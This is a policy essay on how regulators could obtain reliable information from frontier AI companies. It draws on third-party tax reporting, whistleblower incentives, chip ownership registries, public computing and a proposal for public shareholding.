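OpenAI rents computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about both developers from these five companies. The wider cloud market is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

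A legal register would need a stricter definition of ownership than the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* use. Those estimates assign chips to companies informally, because outside investors or data centre developers sometimes own part of a cluster. Without a clear rule, each co-owner could leave the reporting to the others.

Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 machines. Companies' share of those machines' computing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's total, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher.

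In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had only 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, and the hardware in Colossus about $7 billion. Over those years the computing power of the best company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the best public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio of company to public computing power doubles about every two years.

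Pilz and colleagues warn that governments will find it harder to follow what AI can do as companies come to own more of the leading machines, because companies publish less about their research. They suggest requiring companies to report their largest machines and their total computing power. This requirement would be useful only if the reports were accurate.

### Why large companies find it hard to lie

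Tax offices have the same problem with wages. They can't watch every payday, so they make employers report what they pay. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites American figures showing an evasion rate of 56% for personal income with little or no reporting by third parties such as employers, and under 5% for income that third parties report in detail.

This works because a large firm needs accurate records to operate, and many people see them. One of those people might reveal the true figures by mistake, after a quarrel with the boss, or because they disapprove of cheating. Otherwise, an employer and its employees could agree to report lower wages and share the tax they save. The three economists' model predicts that they would report no wages at all if everybody could promise to keep quiet.

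Suppose *N* employees know the true figures, and each has a probability *ε* of revealing them. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*

A firm that gets caught pays the missing tax plus a fine, which is a fraction *θ* of that tax. The expected cost of evading one dollar of tax is (1 + *θ*) dollars times the chance of a leak, and evasion is no longer profitable once this reaches one dollar. The table assumes a fine of half the missing tax and a 1% chance that each informed employee talks.

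| Employees who know | Chance of a leak | Expected cost of evading $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $0.14 |
| 50 | 39% | $0.59 |
| 110 | 67% | $1.00 |
| 500 | 99% | $1.49 |

With about 110 informed employees, the firm is better off reporting honestly, even though the fine is modest and the tax office audits only after a tip.

Rewards for informers lower this number. If the government pays an informer a share *δ* of what it recovers, and the employees split the gains from cheating equally, informing pays more than staying silent once more than 1/*δ* employees are involved. The US tax authority pays 15–30% in large cases, and at 15% the threshold is seven employees.

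The number of people who know about a firm's cheating matters more than the number it employs, and may be far smaller. Kleven and colleagues note that only a few accountants may understand an illegal corporate tax shelter, and that a firm planning to cheat has a reason to keep that group small.

Random audits in Denmark found less evasion in firms with more employees. In 14 rich countries, the growth of taxation over the twentieth century came entirely from taxes for which governments can use firms' records. These patterns fit the model, but they don't show that the risk of leaks caused them. Large firms also have professional accountants and more to lose from a scandal.

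### Warning letters in Chile

An experiment in Chile tested the effect of records more directly. Chilean firms pay a 19% value-added tax on their sales minus their purchases. When one firm buys from another, the buyer wants a receipt because it reduces the buyer's own tax, so both firms record the sale. Shoppers don't have this reason to ask for a receipt.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) describes a study of 445,734 firms, conducted with the Chilean tax authority. The authority sent about 102,000 randomly chosen firms a letter warning that irregularities could lead to an audit. About 18,500 other firms received an appeal to civic duty, another 18,500 or so received a notice about the authority's website, and the remaining 306,605 received nothing.

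After the letter threatening an audit, the median firm's tax payment rose by about 12%, and the effect faded over roughly 15 months. The other two letters had no clear effect, so firms seem to have reacted to the threat of an audit rather than to hearing from the tax office.

The warning had much less effect on reported sales to other firms than on reported sales to consumers. The likely explanation is that firms had already been reporting sales to other firms more honestly, because the buyer's record makes a hidden sale easier for an auditor to catch. If firms had been cheating equally on both kinds of sale, the threat of an audit should have changed reported sales between firms more.

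In a second experiment, the authority chose 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and told half of them to expect an audit. The warned firms' suppliers then paid more tax, but their customers did not. A firm that expects an audit wants its purchases recorded, which makes it harder for its suppliers to hide those sales. Auditors reached only 27% of the firms, partly because of an earthquake, though the share was about the same for warned and unwarned firms.

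Suppliers to the suspected firms had apparently been hiding sales until an audit became likely. Receipts discouraged this only when someone might compare them. The study excluded very large firms, so its findings may not apply to companies like Google.

### Would it work for the hyperscalers?

The number of chips a company owns looks hard to hide. To conceal 10,000 chips, a company would need people at several firms to keep quiet, because a large order involves purchasing, finance, construction and operations staff, and the supplier has its own accounts. Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this to estimate how many chips each hyperscaler owns. Google designs some chips for itself, but these also leave an outside record because Broadcom reports revenue from them.

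Unlike under the Chilean tax, however, the buyer and seller of a chip would have no opposing interests in what they reported to a registry. If the government also taxed chip sales, both might want to underreport them. A legislature could change this by letting companies deduct the cost of chips from their taxable profit only if they had registered the chips. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips for $50 million, including their share of the servers. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the deduction would save the company up to $10.5 million, while a 1% chip tax would be $500,000. The incentive would be weaker for a company making a loss.

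The model gives less reason to expect that anyone would reveal what companies do with the chips. Perhaps a dozen people would know if a developer skipped a safety test or ignored a bad result. If each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that anyone does is only 11%. Many of them would also own shares in the company, which could lose value if they spoke up.

California passed a law in September 2025 that protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but it doesn't pay them. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even an employee who received 15% of that would get only $150,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a few months.

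Companies can also shift their misreporting to things the government can't check. Ecuador's tax authority told almost 8,000 firms that their declared revenue didn't match other records. According to a Cato Institute research brief, the firms then declared more revenue but raised their reported costs by nearly as much. An AI company could similarly register every chip but describe a large training run as ordinary work for customers.

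### Influence without false reports

A company that gets the rules it wants has less need to falsify its reports. Ramzanali cites estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid an effective federal tax rate of 7.9%, Meta 3.6%, Microsoft 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%. The official rate is 21%. Large deductions are legal, so accurate reporting alone would not close this gap.

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on politics. A campaign group called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments, including from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups.

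The companies don't always want the same policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. In 2025 Nvidia opposed a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, while Microsoft and Amazon, which buy its chips, supported it. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence law. A regulator can learn from such disagreements, because each side has a reason to point out what the other leaves out.

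Promises of investment give companies another way to bargain. In April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had dropped plans to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip after the company promised to invest in American data centres. The government restricted the chip within days anyway, then reversed itself again that summer. In August, President Trump announced a tariff of about 100% on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States. He made the announcement beside Apple's chief executive, who had just added $100 billion to the company's American investment plans. These cases show that companies offer investment while seeking favourable rules, but they don't show how often the offer changes a decision.

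The shortage of specialists may be harder for a regulator to overcome. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth over $100 million. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI safety institute, joined Anthropic that year. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He said he would give the money to charity, and the rules barred him from lobbying ministers for the companies. People also move from industry to government. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung had both worked at OpenAI before they took senior posts at the British institute.

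A regulator also has to rely on companies for basic facts. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing at the end of 2025. Google presumably knows the figure much more precisely, and a registry of chip owners wouldn't reveal how much DeepMind uses.

### Could officials learn on public computers?

If a government ran its own AI computers, its staff could train and test models without a company's permission. The US Energy Department's laboratories already run some of the world's largest machines, mainly for science and nuclear weapons research. In 2025, specialists from the department's nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that the filter classified about 96% of conversations correctly in early tests. So public scientists can help make models safer,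 but these specialists mainly contributed their knowledge of weapons, which they didn't learn by running large computers.

The US Department of Energy's newest projects rely on private partners. In October 2025 it announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. Officials can learn from such a project, but they will depend on the companies they work with.

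Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, fully opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government had committed £225 million to it. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing, so its testers can run their own experiments. But the University of Bristol operates the machine, and the institute hired many of its specialists from companies and universities. Neither government seems to have published a study of how much its officials have learned from public computers.

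Isambard-AI has about 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Twenty such machines would have only about 6%, so officials can't use a public cluster of this size to reproduce the most advanced training runs. They can still learn how to test models. A small team can download an open-weight model, check whether a little extra training removes its safeguards, and practise finding abilities that simpler tests miss.

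The regulator could rent the chips instead. At $2.50 an hour each, a thousand H100s would cost about $22 million a year, most of the $28 million requested for CAISI in 2027. Renting is more flexible, but the cloud company could see when the regulator was running large tests, and might be developing the model being tested. A modest cluster reserved for the regulator's testers would probably be a better-value way to build its expertise than a share of a giant machine built for general science.

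### Should the public own shares?

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the public own half of every large AI company. The libertarian magazine Reason, which strongly opposes his bill, describes it in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*. Companies in AI, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics with gross receipts of at least $200 million would pay a 50% tax in newly issued shares. The government would also receive part of any later share issue to keep its stake at half.

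Each year, the fund would pay out 5% of the average value of its shares. Sanders estimates that it could hold $7 trillion, so the payments would total $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The headline wrongly describes the $1,000 as a monthly payment. The $7 trillion estimate relies on current share prices, which the bill would probably reduce.

A seven-member commission would control the government's votes. Congressional leaders would nominate the members, and the president would appoint them for five years. No more than four could belong to one party, and five would need expertise in areas such as national security, privacy or the AI industry. The commission would appoint directors to each company's board in proportion to the government's stake.

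Board seats could give the government information that chip records don't contain. Directors can ask for safety test results, plans for new models and incident reports, and they can question the people responsible. But directors normally have to keep company information confidential, so the law would need to let them share it with a regulator. Directors would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise an evasive answer.

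Owning shares in a company doesn't by itself give a government access to the company's information. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, it agreed to take no board seat and no special rights to information, and to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes several senators' objections to public stakes. Angus King of Maine asks whether the government would pass a regulation that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned, and calls this a "built-in conflict of interest". On Sanders's figures, if a safety rule lowered the value of the fund's shares by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would eventually fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller payment more easily than an accident the rule had prevented.

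To address this conflict, the bill would require the government's directors to vote for public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when that costs the company money. This might influence decisions inside the companies, but it wouldn't bind Congress or the president, who would still set the rules for the companies and would have to answer to everyone who received the payments.

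Mike Rounds of South Dakota worries that the government would be tied to one or two companies when a better one appeared. Tim Kaine of Virginia worries that it would favour companies it partly owned when awarding contracts. A fund that owned half of every large AI company would largely avoid favouring one over another, but it would still give the government a reason to protect them all from new competitors too small to owe the tax.

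If the government did own shares, it could separate the people who manage the investment from those who enforce safety rules, as Norway does with oil. But then the investment managers would have the access to company boards, and the regulator would learn nothing from it unless the law required the managers to share what they learned. A legislature that mainly wants the information could instead require companies to give it directly to the regulator, as the EU's AI Act does, without making the public's income depend on their share prices.
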